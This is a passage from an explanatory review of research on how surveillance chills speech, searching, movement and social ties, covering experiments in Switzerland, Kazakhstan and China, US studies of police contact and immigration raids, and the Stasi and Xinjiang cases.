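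### Six weeks of news stories in Switzerland

These experiments mostly compare groups on one occasion. A larger test, published by Festic and colleagues in 2026, followed the same people for six weeks. They recruited German-speaking internet users from a YouGov panel in September and October 2023, told them the study was about online news, and analysed the 827 who completed at least 12 of the 19 prompts. The sample matched the population in gender, age and education.

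Every three days the participants received a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. Each time, a random draw gave them a 70% chance of a version that mentioned data collection and a 30% chance of one that did not. On one day, for example, the control article covered a new abortion ban in some US states. The other version told of women who were deleting period-tracking apps because they feared that their data could be used under the ban. After reading, participants answered questions that served as three measures:

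- *Sharing opinions.* They rated how comfortable they would feel giving their opinion on the topic online, from 1 to 5.
- *Searching.* They said whether they felt comfortable looking up sensitive information on the topic and, if so, pasted in a link to what they had found.
- *Disclosing.* They answered a personal question, such as whether they were vaccinated against COVID, or chose "I don't feel comfortable answering this question online".

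After a surveillance story, people were less comfortable expressing opinions, searching and disclosing information. Comfort with expressing opinions fell by 0.17 points, equivalent to 17 people in every 100 moving one step down the scale. The odds of being comfortable searching were 13% lower, which would reduce a 50% chance to 46.5%. The reduction is at most about 3.5 percentage points, whatever the starting chance. The odds of being comfortable disclosing information were 23% lower, a reduction of at most 6.5 points.

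These are *within-person* effects, which are differences in the same person at different moments, such as being less comfortable after reading about surveillance than on other days. A *between-person* effect is a difference between people, such as those who read more about surveillance being less comfortable overall. Someone might hesitate for an hour after each story but be as talkative as everyone else by the end of the month, which would give a within-person effect but no between-person one. A between-person effect can also occur without a within-person one. In a survey of 484 Turkish users of X, those who perceived more surveillance were less willing to speak out, but this may be because cautious people are more likely to notice surveillance.

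Comparisons between people in the Swiss experiment mostly showed no significant effect. People who had received a larger share of surveillance stories were significantly less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing personal information. Festic and colleagues conclude that chilling effects are mainly immediate reactions to a situation.

The experiment was unlikely to detect a lasting effect on opinions, though. Everyone had the same 70% chance of receiving a surveillance story each time, so most people received a similar number, typically about 13. The estimated difference between receiving only surveillance stories and receiving none was 0.42 points, so someone who got 15 should differ from someone who got 11 by less than 0.1. Ordinary differences in temperament would hide a difference that small. The 0.42 estimate is larger than the within-person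 effect, but so imprecise that the true value could be zero. And if a story's effect lasted more than three days, it would carry over into the next control article and make the within-person difference look too small.

It is also unclear whether the stories worked by making people feel watched. Participants rated statements such as "My every move is watched online" from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 3.77 after a surveillance story and 3.69 after a control story, and the gap was only 0.04 after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and over time. Comfort with sharing opinions, also rated from 1 to 5, fell by four times as much. Other information in the stories may have contributed. For example, readers of the article on period-tracking apps learned of a specific danger and that other women had already withdrawn. According to Penney's conformity theory, some readers would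 follow those women's example.

The surveillance version did not raise the sense of being watched for two topics, online grooming and household electricity use, and Festic and colleagues left them out of the analysis. Dropping them is reasonable for testing what happens when people feel more watched, but it probably makes the stories look more effective than they were.

Festic and colleagues estimate that the stories' effect on people's comfort with sharing opinions ranged from a fall of 0.50 to a rise of 0.17. If individual effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, the stories made about one person in six more comfortable. They call this a "warming effect" and suggest that it is caused by reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom. Women, older people and people with less education were less comfortable to begin with, but there was no consistent evidence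 that the stories affected them more.

Festic and colleagues also invited 33 participants to focus groups the following spring and showed them their own results. Most said the results fitted how they behave. Some thought they held back less in the study than in daily life because they trusted the university, so Festic and colleagues believe they underestimated the effect. They may be right, but it is hard for participants to dispute their results in front of the researchers who have just presented them.

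### A reminder of surveillance in Kazakhstan

Swiss internet users have little reason to fear that the police will pursue them for an opinion, but people in Kazakhstan have more. In January 2022, fighting followed mass protests there, hundreds of people died, and the authorities arrested thousands. People must register SIM cards with an identity document. In 2019 the government made people install a certificate that let it decrypt internet traffic, though it used this for only about three weeks.

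Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people there online in November 2023. He randomly gave them one of three introductions. The first had standard instructions, the second added that the government might be able to access information about online activity, and the third assured people that encryption kept their answers confidential. He then asked whether four things were justified. Three were politically sensitive, and the fourth, working more than 50 hours a week, was a harmless comparison. People could answer "justified", "not justified" or "prefer not to answer".

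The table gives the percentage who chose each answer after the standard instructions and, in brackets, how many percentage points higher or lower it was after the reminder of surveillance.

| Is it justified? | Justified | Not justified | Prefer not to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining protests for political change | 32.3 (−2.5) | 39.1 (−1.4) | 28.6 (+4.0) |
| Helping Russia avoid Western sanctions | 29.7 (−0.4) | 38.6 (−2.1) | 31.7 (+2.5) |
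| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 25.1 (+0.9) | 43.3 (−4.2) | 31.6 (+3.2) |

On average, the reminder raised refusals by about three points. Most of this rise came from the protest question, since the increase was not significant for the sanctions question and only marginally significant for the invasion question. Refusals on the question about working hours did not change.

On the invasion, nearly all the lost answers came from people who would have called it unjustified, while support rose slightly. Anyone who ignored the refusals would see opposition fall from 63% to about 60% of those who gave an opinion, even if nobody had changed their mind. Karpa did not test these shifts separately, so they are only suggestive.

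The effect was concentrated among the third of respondents who followed foreign media. The reminder raised their refusals by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa suggests that well-informed people know better which subjects are dangerous. He also suggests that the other respondents may already have been keeping quiet and had little more to hold back, since foreign-media users refused about 12 points less often to begin with. The people most affected by the reminder were therefore not the most silent. The foreign media category also includes Russian channels, about a third of which openly opposed the Russian government. Higher education, another sign of being well informed, made no significant difference.

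The assurance of privacy had no measurable effect. Karpa suggests that people feel a loss of privacy more strongly than a gain, and concludes that privacy technology is no solution to growing surveillance. That conclusion goes too far, because participants received no privacy technology. They only read a sentence about encryption, in a country whose government had already tried to break encryption, and could not check whether the sentence was true. Karpa acknowledges that the message may also have been less striking than the reminder.

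### What people say they would do

Surveys can cover far more situations than an experiment. In March 2014, Penney (2017, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*) asked 1,212 American internet users how they would react if the government were monitoring people's online activity, if it had passed a vaguely worded law against cyberbullying with heavy penalties, if they received a legal notice about something they had posted, if they saw a friend post about receiving such a notice, or if an internet company were monitoring them. The table gives the percentage who agreed; a dash means that Penney gives no figure.

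| Scenario | Less likely to speak or write on some topics | More careful about what they say | More careful about searches | Less likely to share their own content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal legal notice | 75 | 81 | 59 | 72 |
| Government surveillance | 62 | 78 | 78 | 60 |
| A friend's legal notice | – | 76 | 77 | – |
| Vague cyberbullying law | 39 | 69 | – | 34 |
| Company surveillance | – | 61 | 65 | – |

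The personal notice had the largest effect on speech and sharing. It is also the only scenario in which the respondent knows for certain that someone has singled them out and which post caused it. This supports the previous section's suggestion that a specific letter may chill people more than a secret score. For searching, the friend's notice had far more effect than the respondent's own. Penney suggests this is because the friend had got into trouble for illegal downloading, and people find downloads by searching.

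People who had followed the news about the NSA more closely expected surveillance to affect them more, though the link was weak. Younger people also expected to be affected more. Neither finding fits well with the later experiments. Stubenvoll and Binder's students were no more inhibited after learning about data collection, and age made no difference to how people reacted to the stories in the Swiss experiment.

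The percentages in surveys are much higher than those in the experiments. In a 2020 Swiss survey, between 20% and 45% of internet users said they held back in various ways because of data collection. Penney's book cites a survey of more than 2,200 American social media users, taken after news broke in 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data from 87 million Facebook profiles. Of those surveyed, 42% said they had changed their behavior on Facebook, and 10% said they had deleted or deactivated their accounts.

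Part of the gap between surveys and experiments arises because they measure different things. A survey counts anyone who holds back at all, perhaps on one topic, while an experiment measures how much one more reminder changes a particular answer. Asking people whether surveillance would make them more careful also suggests the answer, and they can say yes without changing what they do. Penney chose his scenarios partly to avoid relying on general attitudes to privacy, but people's predictions about how they would respond to an imagined law are still weak evidence of how they would behave.

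Researchers also disagree about what counts as a chilling effect. Strycharz and Segijn (2024), in *Chilling Effects as a Result of Corporate Surveillance in Digital Communication*, asked 148 Americans and 156 Dutch people about advertisers who show the same brand on television and on a viewer's phone at the same time. Americans were more inclined to change their habits, while the Dutch were more inclined to watch more television. Strycharz and Segijn treat both increases and decreases in media use as chilling effects. Under the definition used here, watching more television is not a chilling effect, because the viewer hasn't given anything up.

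### How to measure silence

All these studies have to infer self-censorship indirectly, because nobody can record a remark that a person decided not to make. Fewer page views may mean fear or boredom, and "prefer not to answer" may mean fear, indifference or no opinion. Karpa's random assignment helps because people with no opinion should be equally common in every group, so the reminder must have caused the extra refusals. But random assignment cannot show how many of the 29% to 32% who refused without a reminder were also afraid.

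A *list experiment* can estimate how many people hide their views. Researchers show people a list of statements and ask only how many they agree with, not which ones. A random half of the people see an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts is the share who agree with it. Comparing this with the share who agree when asked openly shows how many people conceal their view. Karpa notes that his three points are modest beside the self-censorship that Robinson and Tannenberg found with list experiments in China. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a list experiment estimates how much people hide in total, while Karpa measured how much more they hide after reading one sentence.

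The Swiss participants and Kazakh respondents were still under surveillance in the control condition, and many of them knew it. Experiments like these vary how much people think about surveillance, while the amount of surveillance stays the same. A small effect could therefore mean that surveillance has hardly any chilling effect, or that it had already had a large one on everyone in the study. White and Zimbardo came closer to varying surveillance itself, because only some of their speakers believed that the police might see the recording.

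People who are very frightened may also never enter the data. Of the 28,201 people who began Karpa's survey, only 5,025 finished it, passed the quality checks and counted as unique respondents. Most dropouts left on the first pages, before he had mentioned surveillance, so the reminder did not drive them away. But nobody knows how many left because they distrust political surveys. The Swiss participants had agreed to let a market research company question them for six weeks, which very private people would probably refuse.

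How comfortable people say they feel is also different from what they do. The Swiss question about sharing opinions concerned a post that nobody had to write. The other two measures came closer to behaviour, since participants had to run a search and paste the result, or withhold a fact from the researchers. But telling a university about a vaccination is different from telling an employer or a government. Wikipedia's page counts record real behaviour, but they don't show the reasons for it. The strongest case for a chilling effect combines the experiments with the traffic data. Experiments show that reminders of surveillance can make people hold back slightly, and real traffic moved in the same direction when people around the world received such a reminder.

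Whether a small drop in what people say or look up matters depends on who is holding back and whether the effect lasts. A three-point drop matters little if the same people speak up again the next day. It matters more if the missing answers are mostly those of critics, as they may have been on the invasion of Ukraine, or if each reminder of surveillance has a lasting effect, as the model by Büchi and colleagues assumes. Neither Preibusch's data nor the Swiss experiment gives much support to that assumption. Penney's Wikipedia data may support it, but only if one excludes the Hamas article and accepts that fear explains the later decline.

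### The criteria never changed

In the months before and after the Snowden leaks, ordinary readers had no way to know which searches or page views might attract the NSA's attention, so anyone who avoided the article on dirty bombs was guessing that reading it might. The list from which Penney took his terms had been available online since 2012, but he does not assume that readers had seen it.

The experiments also cannot isolate the effect of secret criteria. Karpa reminded people that the government might have access to their data, but did not tell them which answers would cause trouble. Some of the Swiss articles gave readers a hint, such as that data from a period-tracking app might be used under an abortion ban, but Festic and colleagues did not compare articles with and without such hints. In Penney's survey, a surveillance programme with no stated rule had a larger effect on speech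 than a law with a stated but vague rule. But the two scenarios also differed in whether anyone was watching and whether there was a stated penalty, so the larger effect may not be due to secrecy.

Karpa's finding on foreign media is the closest thing to evidence about the criteria. If he is right that well-informed people reacted more because they knew which subjects were dangerous, then knowing the criteria increased self-censorship on those subjects. But he did not assign people to watch foreign media, and those who watch it differ from other people in many ways.

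A variation on Karpa's experiment would show more clearly whether secrecy leads to over-compliance. One group would read only the reminder, and another would also read a list of the subjects that the government monitors. If secrecy does lead to over-compliance, the first group should refuse more questions, including harmless ones such as the one about working hours. In Karpa's experiment, the reminder did not increase refusals on that question. His respondents seem to have known roughly which answers were risky, or at least to have believed they did.

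## Does surveillance change where people go?

People often stay away from places where they expect the authorities to find them. The best measurements of this come from studies of police contact and immigration raids, where people fear arrest as well as observation. When people mainly fear observation, the evidence is mostly what they tell interviewers.

### Staying out of the records

Brayne (2014), in *Surveillance and System Avoidance*, uses the term *system avoidance* for staying away from institutions that keep formal records, for fear that the police will see those records. Hospitals, banks, employers and schools check people's identity and keep files on them, while churches and volunteer groups mostly do not. If this fear affects where people go, those who have had trouble with the police should avoid hospitals but not churches.

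Brayne tested this with a national survey of 15,170 Americans aged 18 to 26. Nearly one in five had been in contact with the criminal justice system, though almost half of those had only been stopped and questioned by an officer. After adjusting for education, race, drug use, theft, violence and other traits, she found that people with any contact had 31% higher odds of going without medical care they thought they needed, 19% higher odds of having no bank account, and 31% higher odds of neither studying nor working. They were no less likely to volunteer or take part in religious activities.

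Brayne also gives the medical gap as 22% versus 30%, but a 31% increase in the odds would raise 22% only to 27%. In another comparison, which is easier to interpret, she matched each person who had an arrest, conviction or prison term with a similar person who had none of these.

| | With an arrest, conviction or prison term | Similar people without |
|---|---|---|
| Went without medical care they needed | 32.1% | 28.2% |
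| Had no bank account | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Neither studied nor worked | 15.7% | 12.6% |
| Did no volunteering | 74.8% | 75.3% |
| Took no part in religious groups | 83.7% | 81.8% |

Only the differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. Brayne also looked at how the same people changed over several years. Those who went from no contact to an arrest or worse had 48% higher odds of going without care, so a lasting trait such as impulsiveness can't explain the whole pattern.

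Nobody asked the respondents why they stayed away, and Brayne acknowledges that the data cannot test her explanation directly. Lack of money could also explain their absence, since clinics and banks cost money and prayer groups usually don't, and an arrest can leave someone with fines or without a job. Brayne controlled for health insurance, though, and her result for bank accounts still appeared among people who had a job throughout.

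Her findings on welfare are harder to explain by fear of records. People with police contact were no less likely to claim food stamps, although welfare offices keep detailed files and the police had used them to catch people. Under Operation Talon, officials phoned people with outstanding warrants and told them that there was a problem with their benefits, or that they were due a bonus. When they came to the welfare office, a sheriff's officer served the warrant. The scheme led to more than 10,000 arrests between 1997 and 2006. People with police contact may have needed the food too badly to stay away.

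People who do avoid records may have only a vague idea of what the records could do to them. Brayne cites O'Brien's finding that welfare recipients avoided banks because they feared something in their transactions would disqualify them. They did so even in states that did not ask for bank records. Recipients in those states were over-complying with a criterion that did not exist, and a published list of what the welfare office checked might have prevented some of this.

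The sociologist Alice Goffman reported that men in a poor neighbourhood of Philadelphia avoided hospitals, even for the birth of their children, in case police checked the admission records. Some people with no case pending still thought the police would find a reason to hold them. The law professor Steven Lubet later disputed Goffman's account of the hospital checks, but people can avoid hospitals because they fear such checks, whether or not the checks happen.

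### Schools and streets during immigration raids

On 7 January 2025, US border agents began an unannounced operation in California's Central Valley, a farming region with many immigrant workers. *Recent immigration raids increased student absences* (Dee, 2025) compared daily absences in five school districts there with the seasonal pattern of the two previous school years. Absences rose by 22% after the raids began and were about as high in February as in January. The increase was about 31% in kindergarten through fifth grade but only 8% in high school. In a district more than 200 miles away, absences rose by about 6%, which could have been due to chance.

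School absences in Charlotte, North Carolina, more than tripled in November 2025, two days after federal agents arrived, according to LA School Report's *As ICE Actions Ramp Up, Study Cites 81K Lost School Days* (2025). But Dee cites an earlier study in which spikes in arrests had no clear effect on attendance, because families with undocumented members live with the threat all the time.

Camp, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Immigration Enforcement Actions and Empty Desks*, separated the immediate reaction to enforcement from the lasting one. They followed individual students in a north-eastern city, given the pseudonym Liberty City. After President Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, the chance that a foreign-born student would miss a given day rose by 2.2 percentage points, from 5.9%. Local arrests caused small additional increases on the day of the arrest and the day after.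 Most of the rise was also present on days when nobody had reported agents in the city.

Older students in Liberty City reacted more than younger ones, the opposite of what Dee found. Camp and colleagues suggest that older students decide for themselves whether to go, while Dee suggests that parents most fear being separated from their youngest children. Dee could not tell which students were immigrants, so his figures also depend on how many children in each age group had immigrant parents.

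Both studies measured movement, but neither shows an effect of surveillance. Families probably feared that agents would stop them on the way to school or take a parent while the children were in class. In 2024 the Liberty City schools had barred staff from sharing undocumented students' information with federal agencies, and absences rose anyway. Fear that schools would share this information is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the rise, unless families did not know about the rule or did not trust it.

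A study by Alsan and Yang, which Camp and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing the effect of data sharing. It examines Secure Communities, a federal programme that checks the fingerprints of people in local jails against immigration records. After the programme reached an area, fewer Hispanic households headed by citizens claimed benefits such as food stamps. The government cannot deport citizens, but it may be able to deport their relatives. The drop was smaller in sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. People seem to have responded to what might happen to their information, but the programme also changed the real risk of deportation, so this study too is partly evidence about enforcement.

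Families could not easily tell whom the agents were looking for. The border agency described the Central Valley operation as a targeted search for unauthorised immigrants with criminal records, and reported 78 arrests. Other observers described a dragnet in places where immigrant workers gather, with about 1,000 detentions. Parents with no criminal record would have felt fairly safe if they believed the agency, but they had good reason to doubt it.

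There is less evidence on streets and clinics. *Learning Under Threat* (2026), by the campaign group National Parents Union, describes children in Minnesota staying at home because a caregiver was afraid for anyone to leave the house. Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* notes that immigration agents are scanning faces in the field and obtaining health records from Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Immigrants therefore have a reason to avoid doctors even where there are no raids. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to compare appointments before and after patients learned that agents could see the records.

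### Mosques and number plates

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the New York Police Department mapped the city's Muslim communities without suspecting the people in them of any crime. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), it concentrated on neighbourhoods where people had one of 28 "ancestries of interest". The ACLU also says that officers in parked cars photographed people going into mosques and wrote down their number plates, and that the police aimed cameras on light poles at the mosques. Informants reported on sermons and passed on the names of people who attended.

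The Associated Press revealed the NYPD's surveillance of Muslims in 2011. Two years later, civil-liberties groups published *Mapping Muslims*, which draws on 57 interviews. The ACLU's *NYPD surveillance causes Muslim fear, chills religious freedom* summarises the report as finding that some Muslims went to mosques less often and refused to wear traditional clothes. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a Brooklyn imam from the report who said that people told him they would pray at home because of the police camera outside the mosque.

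The interviews are clearer evidence about surveillance than the school absences, because worshippers mostly faced observation rather than raids. But the groups that collected them were campaigning against the programme, and interviews cannot show how many people stayed away or for how long. Worshippers who avoided the mosque may also have feared the informants more than the camera. The police encouraged informants to start conversations and report the replies, so a careless remark could have had consequences.

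Muslims in New York could learn some of the criteria, because the police published a report on "radicalisation" in 2007. It listed supposed signs such as growing a beard, wearing traditional Islamic clothing, giving up alcohol and becoming involved in social activism. People who stopped wearing traditional clothes were avoiding one of these signs, although they could have guessed that it mattered without reading the report. Publishing criteria like these does little to reduce a chilling effect, because they describe ordinary religious and political life, and publishing them may even show people which parts of that life to give up.

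There is little evidence on whether automatic plate readers change where people drive. These readers, which companies such as Flock Safety sell to police forces across the United States, let police collect number plates on a much larger scale than officers in parked cars could. The stops described earlier, such as that of Grace Knowles, show how police use the data, but not whether other drivers have changed their routes. Researchers could measure this by comparing traffic on roads with and without readers, before and after drivers learned where the readers were. Drivers who don't know the criteria might even make themselves look more suspicious by taking a detour, since back roads and missing sightings can both count against them.

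### China's health codes

During the Covid pandemic, China used an app to restrict where people could go. Cities and provinces introduced *health codes* from early 2020, and by late that year the central government was urging them to recognise each other's codes, according to DigiChina's *China's COVID Apps*. The app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which they had to show almost everywhere. People with a yellow or red code could not enter restaurants or hotels, use public transport or leave the city, according to the South China Morning Post's *The colour-coded Covid app that's become part of life in China*.

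People knew roughly how China's COVID health codes worked. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China's COVID health apps being used for social and political control* (2022), the app used phone-network data and test results, and turned yellow if someone had been in the same spot as an infected person, or red if they had tested positive. The details were much less clear. Human Rights Watch (2020) found that Zhejiang province had published seven criteria for a red code, but one of them, "belonging to groups relevant to the epidemic", could apply to almost anyone. Local governments could also make their own rules, and the way back to green varied from place to place.

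Some rules were precise enough to plan around. In October 2022, a district of Shenzhen let people into public places only if they had tested negative in the previous 24 hours.

*Red, Yellow, Green*, co-written by a resident of the district, describes free testing stations in almost every gated community. They were open from 6pm to 10pm, when most people were coming home from work. Residents could get tested in the evening and know they could go out the next day.

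Where the rule was unclear, people could only react. Zhang reports in the *South China Morning Post* that William Wei went to a Beijing park for a run with his wife. When he scanned the code at the entrance, he got a pop-up warning that he might have crossed paths with someone at risk or travelled through a risky area, and that he could be legally responsible if the outbreak spread. Wei cancelled his plans, signed forms about his recent movements and took a test. A woman in Minquan, a county in Henan province, told Sixth Tone that her code had turned red although she had not left home, and that it went back to green the next night.

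In June 2022, some people planned to travel to Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan, to protest because rural banks had frozen their savings. According to Fortune (2022), several tested the hidden rules by scanning the codes of Zhengzhou venues from outside the city, and their own health codes turned red. Others arrived with green codes that then changed, and the police told them to go home. Official data showed no risk areas in the city at the time. Zhengzhou later punished five officials over the codes, so the protesters had correctly inferred a criterion unrelated to Covid.

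The codes also made some people more willing to go out. In April 2020 a woman named Wu, on her way to see retailers in Wuhan, told the Associated Press that people with red or yellow codes were "definitely not running around outside" and that she felt safe (Medical Xpress, 2020).

These accounts describe individuals, not how the population moved. *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (Liu, 2021) also relies on interviews and media reports. Even with complete travel records, it would be hard to isolate the effect of surveillance, because lockdowns and fear of the virus also kept people at home. The app also restricted movement directly, since people with a red code were refused entry. Someone who stayed at home to keep a green code was avoiding both surveillance and punishment.

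### Cameras, facial recognition and protests

Facial recognition makes it riskier to attend a protest, because the police can identify people from video afterwards. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it reduces unrest in China. Police forces there buy more of it after unrest, so comparing places with and without it would be misleading. The study instead used the weather, which affects how likely unrest is and which the police do not control.

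Beraja and colleagues found that weather favourable to unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police had bought substantially more facial recognition (one standard deviation more). Where the police had built up both facial recognition and cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other government departments. But the study counted events and didn't measure people's decisions, so unrest may have fallen because people were afraid to attend, or because the police found the organisers first.

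*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, tries to separate these explanations by comparing the positions of cameras in China, found in 8.2 million street-view images, with the locations of 136,330 protests. Cameras reduced protests only within 200 metres, and only in the most heavily monitored places. Some protests appeared to have moved 200 to 400 metres away, and the number of cameras had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, which the paper attributes mainly to the police stopping organisers before a protest could grow.

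This is the most direct measurement of people moving to avoid surveillance, though the evidence that protests moved nearby is only suggestive. Moving nearby would also fit what protesters could know, since they can see a camera and meet round the corner but cannot see whether the police run facial recognition on the footage.

The American evidence on attendance is weaker. In 2022 Karpa and Michael Rochlitz asked Americans about a hypothetical government system that combined facial recognition with other data, and told some of them that it could identify people at an unauthorised protest. They measured support for the system, not willingness to attend a protest. *Race, space, and surveillance* (Remster and Kramer, 2018) used the same national survey as Brayne and found that system avoidance was not specific to men of colour. According to The Society Pages, it also found that people whom the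 police had stopped were more likely to attend political rallies. Contact with the police may have angered people into protesting, or people who go to rallies may meet more police.

*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) came closest to separating the effect of surveillance from the effect of punishment. In March 2019, Xu gave 539 Chinese university students a story in which their university had moved students into a worse dormitory and refused to refund the difference in rent, and the students could complain online to the Ministry of Education. He reminded everyone that taking part could lead to interrogation and a demerit on their record. He then told some that the university was monitoring students digitally, some that it was using informants, and the rest that it did not know who was taking part. The possible punishment was the same for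 all three groups, so they differed only in the chance of being identified.

Digital surveillance reduced students' willingness to join the complaint by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 4, equivalent to 28 in every 100 students moving down one step. It also made them less willing to express their discontent online, but barely changed what they would say in front of fellow students. Like the protesters who may have moved a few streets from the cameras, they held back mainly where they expected to be watched. But the protest was imaginary, and joining it did not require going anywhere. The students also knew exactly what the university would punish, so the experiment cannot show what secret criteria would have added.

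Students also guessed what share of their hall would take part. The average guess was 43.7%, and digital surveillance lowered it by 15.8 points. Xu's analysis suggests that this drop was the main reason they became less willing to join. He had told them that a larger complaint was more likely to succeed, so students who expected others to stay out had less to gain by taking the risk.

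## Does surveillance weaken social ties?

Surveillance can make people trust each other less and spend less time together. In East Germany, where the watchers were mostly human informers, the loss of trust lasted for years after the secret police were gone. The evidence on computer systems that analyse people's contacts is weaker, and comes mainly from police software and records in one region of China and from interviews with activists who describe friends, employers and relatives keeping their distance.

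### Guilt by association

People can choose what to post and which road to take, but not what their friends do. This is a problem when a system analyses networks, because knowing someone can then be one of the criteria. For example, the police might collect phone records and raise the risk score of everyone who has called a suspect. Treating people as suspects because of whom they know rather than what they have done is called *guilt by association*.

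To avoid being flagged because of their contacts, people have to judge which contacts are safe. Even if they knew the criteria, they would also need to know what the system has recorded about each contact. For example, they cannot look up whether the system has flagged a cousin.

People who don't know who has been flagged are likely to drop some contacts who haven't been. Suppose someone values a close friendship at 10 and an acquaintance at 1, and loses 50 for each flagged person they stay in touch with. If the authorities published the names, this person would drop only the people on the list. If the names are secret, they are better off dropping any acquaintance with more than a 2% chance of being flagged, and any close friend with more than a 20% chance. They would therefore drop acquaintances first, especially those who seem political.

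Dropping contacts no longer protects people if the system also counts the contacts of their contacts. Someone with 30 contacts, each with a 1% chance of being flagged, has a 26% chance of knowing at least one flagged person. If each contact knows 30 other people, that adds 900 people, at least one of whom is almost certain to be flagged. People might as well keep the friends they have, since choosing friends carefully won't protect them.

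People also cut ties to protect the other person. In *Digital surveillance is breaking activist mental health* (2026), Gina Romero, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, describes activists who have to choose between giving up their public work and cutting off their parents or children to shield them from monitoring. Exiles face a similar choice. The Citizen Lab (2026) reports that governments monitor exiles' social networks to expose their contacts at home, so an exile who phones a friend may put the friend in danger.

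Informers damage ties in a different way, because the danger is that a friend will report you. People can reduce that danger by avoiding anyone they do not trust. When a system analyses phone records, the danger comes from the record of the call, so calling a loyal friend is as risky as calling a disloyal one.

### Informers in East Germany

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had nearly 190,000 unofficial informers in a country of about 16 million people. Many informers reported on colleagues, neighbours or friends.

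Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, asked whether counties with more Stasi informers had less trust after Germany reunified in 1990. Simply comparing counties could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers around important factories or where residents were already discontented, and trust in those places might have been low anyway.

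They therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of a regional border. Such counties tend to have similar industries and histories, but they answered to different regional Stasi offices, which did not all recruit informers at the same rate. For example, one farming county might have had five informers per 1,000 residents and another a few miles away three, only because a border ran between them. If people in the first county trust each other less afterwards, the informers are the likely reason. Economists call this a *border discontinuity design*.

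Lichter and colleagues combined it with an *instrumental variable*, a way of using only some of the variation in a cause. They used the differences in informer numbers that came from how the Stasi was organised, and set aside those that might reflect local conditions. An earlier version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), also adjusted its economic results for fixed differences between counties, to avoid attributing a county's long-standing poverty to the Stasi.

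Where there had been more informers, people had persistently lower trust in each other and in institutions. A 2016 version also found that they took part in fewer social activities. The economic costs were also large. Through the 1990s and 2000s, counties that had had more informers had fewer self-employed people and higher unemployment, and more of their residents moved away. The 2015 version also found fewer patents per person. Lower trust could explain some of this, since people who start a business have to rely on lenders, suppliers and customers they hardly know.

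Lichter and colleagues attribute these effects to surveillance itself, and their design is the strongest available on social ties. But the Stasi probably also found more people to punish where it had more informers, so some of the distrust may come from arrests and ruined careers. From 1992 people could read their own files, and many learned which friend or colleague had reported on them. Some of the lasting damage may come from these discoveries rather than from years of not knowing. Every county had informers, so the study measures the effect of having more of them and cannot show the full harm the Stasi did.

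The study also cannot show how much secrecy added to the effect of surveillance, because the Stasi concealed its informers' identities everywhere. East Germans in both kinds of county had to guess which remarks would go into a file.

The result probably does not carry over to algorithms, because a camera or a database does not give people a reason to suspect the colleague at the next desk. In Xu's experiment with Chinese students, informers reduced students' trust in the people around them, whereas digital monitoring did not. But Xu did not tell the students that the university would judge them by their friends. People who were told this could still trust their friends and yet have a reason to avoid them.

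### The Xinjiang platform

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, have used people's relationships as criteria on a very large scale. According to SecurityWeek, their Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects data from facial-recognition cameras, police checkpoints, banking records, home visits and "wifi sniffers", which detect nearby phones. It then picks out people for officials to investigate, and the authorities have sent some of them to political education camps.

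The government did not publish the criteria, but the campaign group Human Rights Watch uncovered many of them. In early 2018 it obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, then worked with Cure53, a German security firm, to *reverse engineer* it, which means working out how a finished program operates. Officials received instructions through the app on whom to investigate and what to record about them, so its code showed what the system treated as suspicious.

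Most of the behavior flagged by a police app used in Xinjiang was lawful and ordinary. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the app treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which hide what a user does online. It also flagged people who used more electricity than normal, used a phone registered to someone else, or often avoided their own front door. Officials also had to investigate people related to someone who had a new phone number or foreign links.

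The system also counted it against people if they did not socialise with their neighbours. Residents could therefore get into trouble either for knowing the wrong people or for keeping to themselves. Because the criteria were secret, someone who avoided everyone to stay safe would have met one of them without realising it.

A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees, which Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analysed, shows that contact with one person abroad could lead to detention. One woman, whom it calls Ms T, was listed for "links to sensitive countries". The list recorded four calls she had received from a foreign number in March 2017, with their length to the second. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, Ms T's sister answered. She said that the police had questioned Ms T about her because she lived abroad. The sister had had no direct contact with her family in Xinjiang since then.

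Uyghurs abroad told Human Rights Watch that relatives in Xinjiang had deleted them from the messaging app WeChat or asked them not to call. Residents could correctly guess, without seeing the criteria, that foreign calls were dangerous, because they saw who disappeared after making them. Other criteria were much harder to work out, even for someone the system had already flagged. One man told Human Rights Watch that an alarm went off when he walked into a shopping mall a week after his release from detention. The police advised him to avoid public places, and when he asked whether he should just stay at home, they agreed that would be better.

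This is good evidence of what the system counted, but weaker evidence of how people reacted. The app was only the part of the system that officials used, so its code does not show how the platform weighed one fact against another. The accounts come from people who had left Xinjiang or had relatives there, and nobody knows how many families stopped calling. The accounts also do not separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of the punishment that followed, because people who risked internment for a phone call had reason to stop calling whether a computer or a neighbour reported them.

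### Interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe

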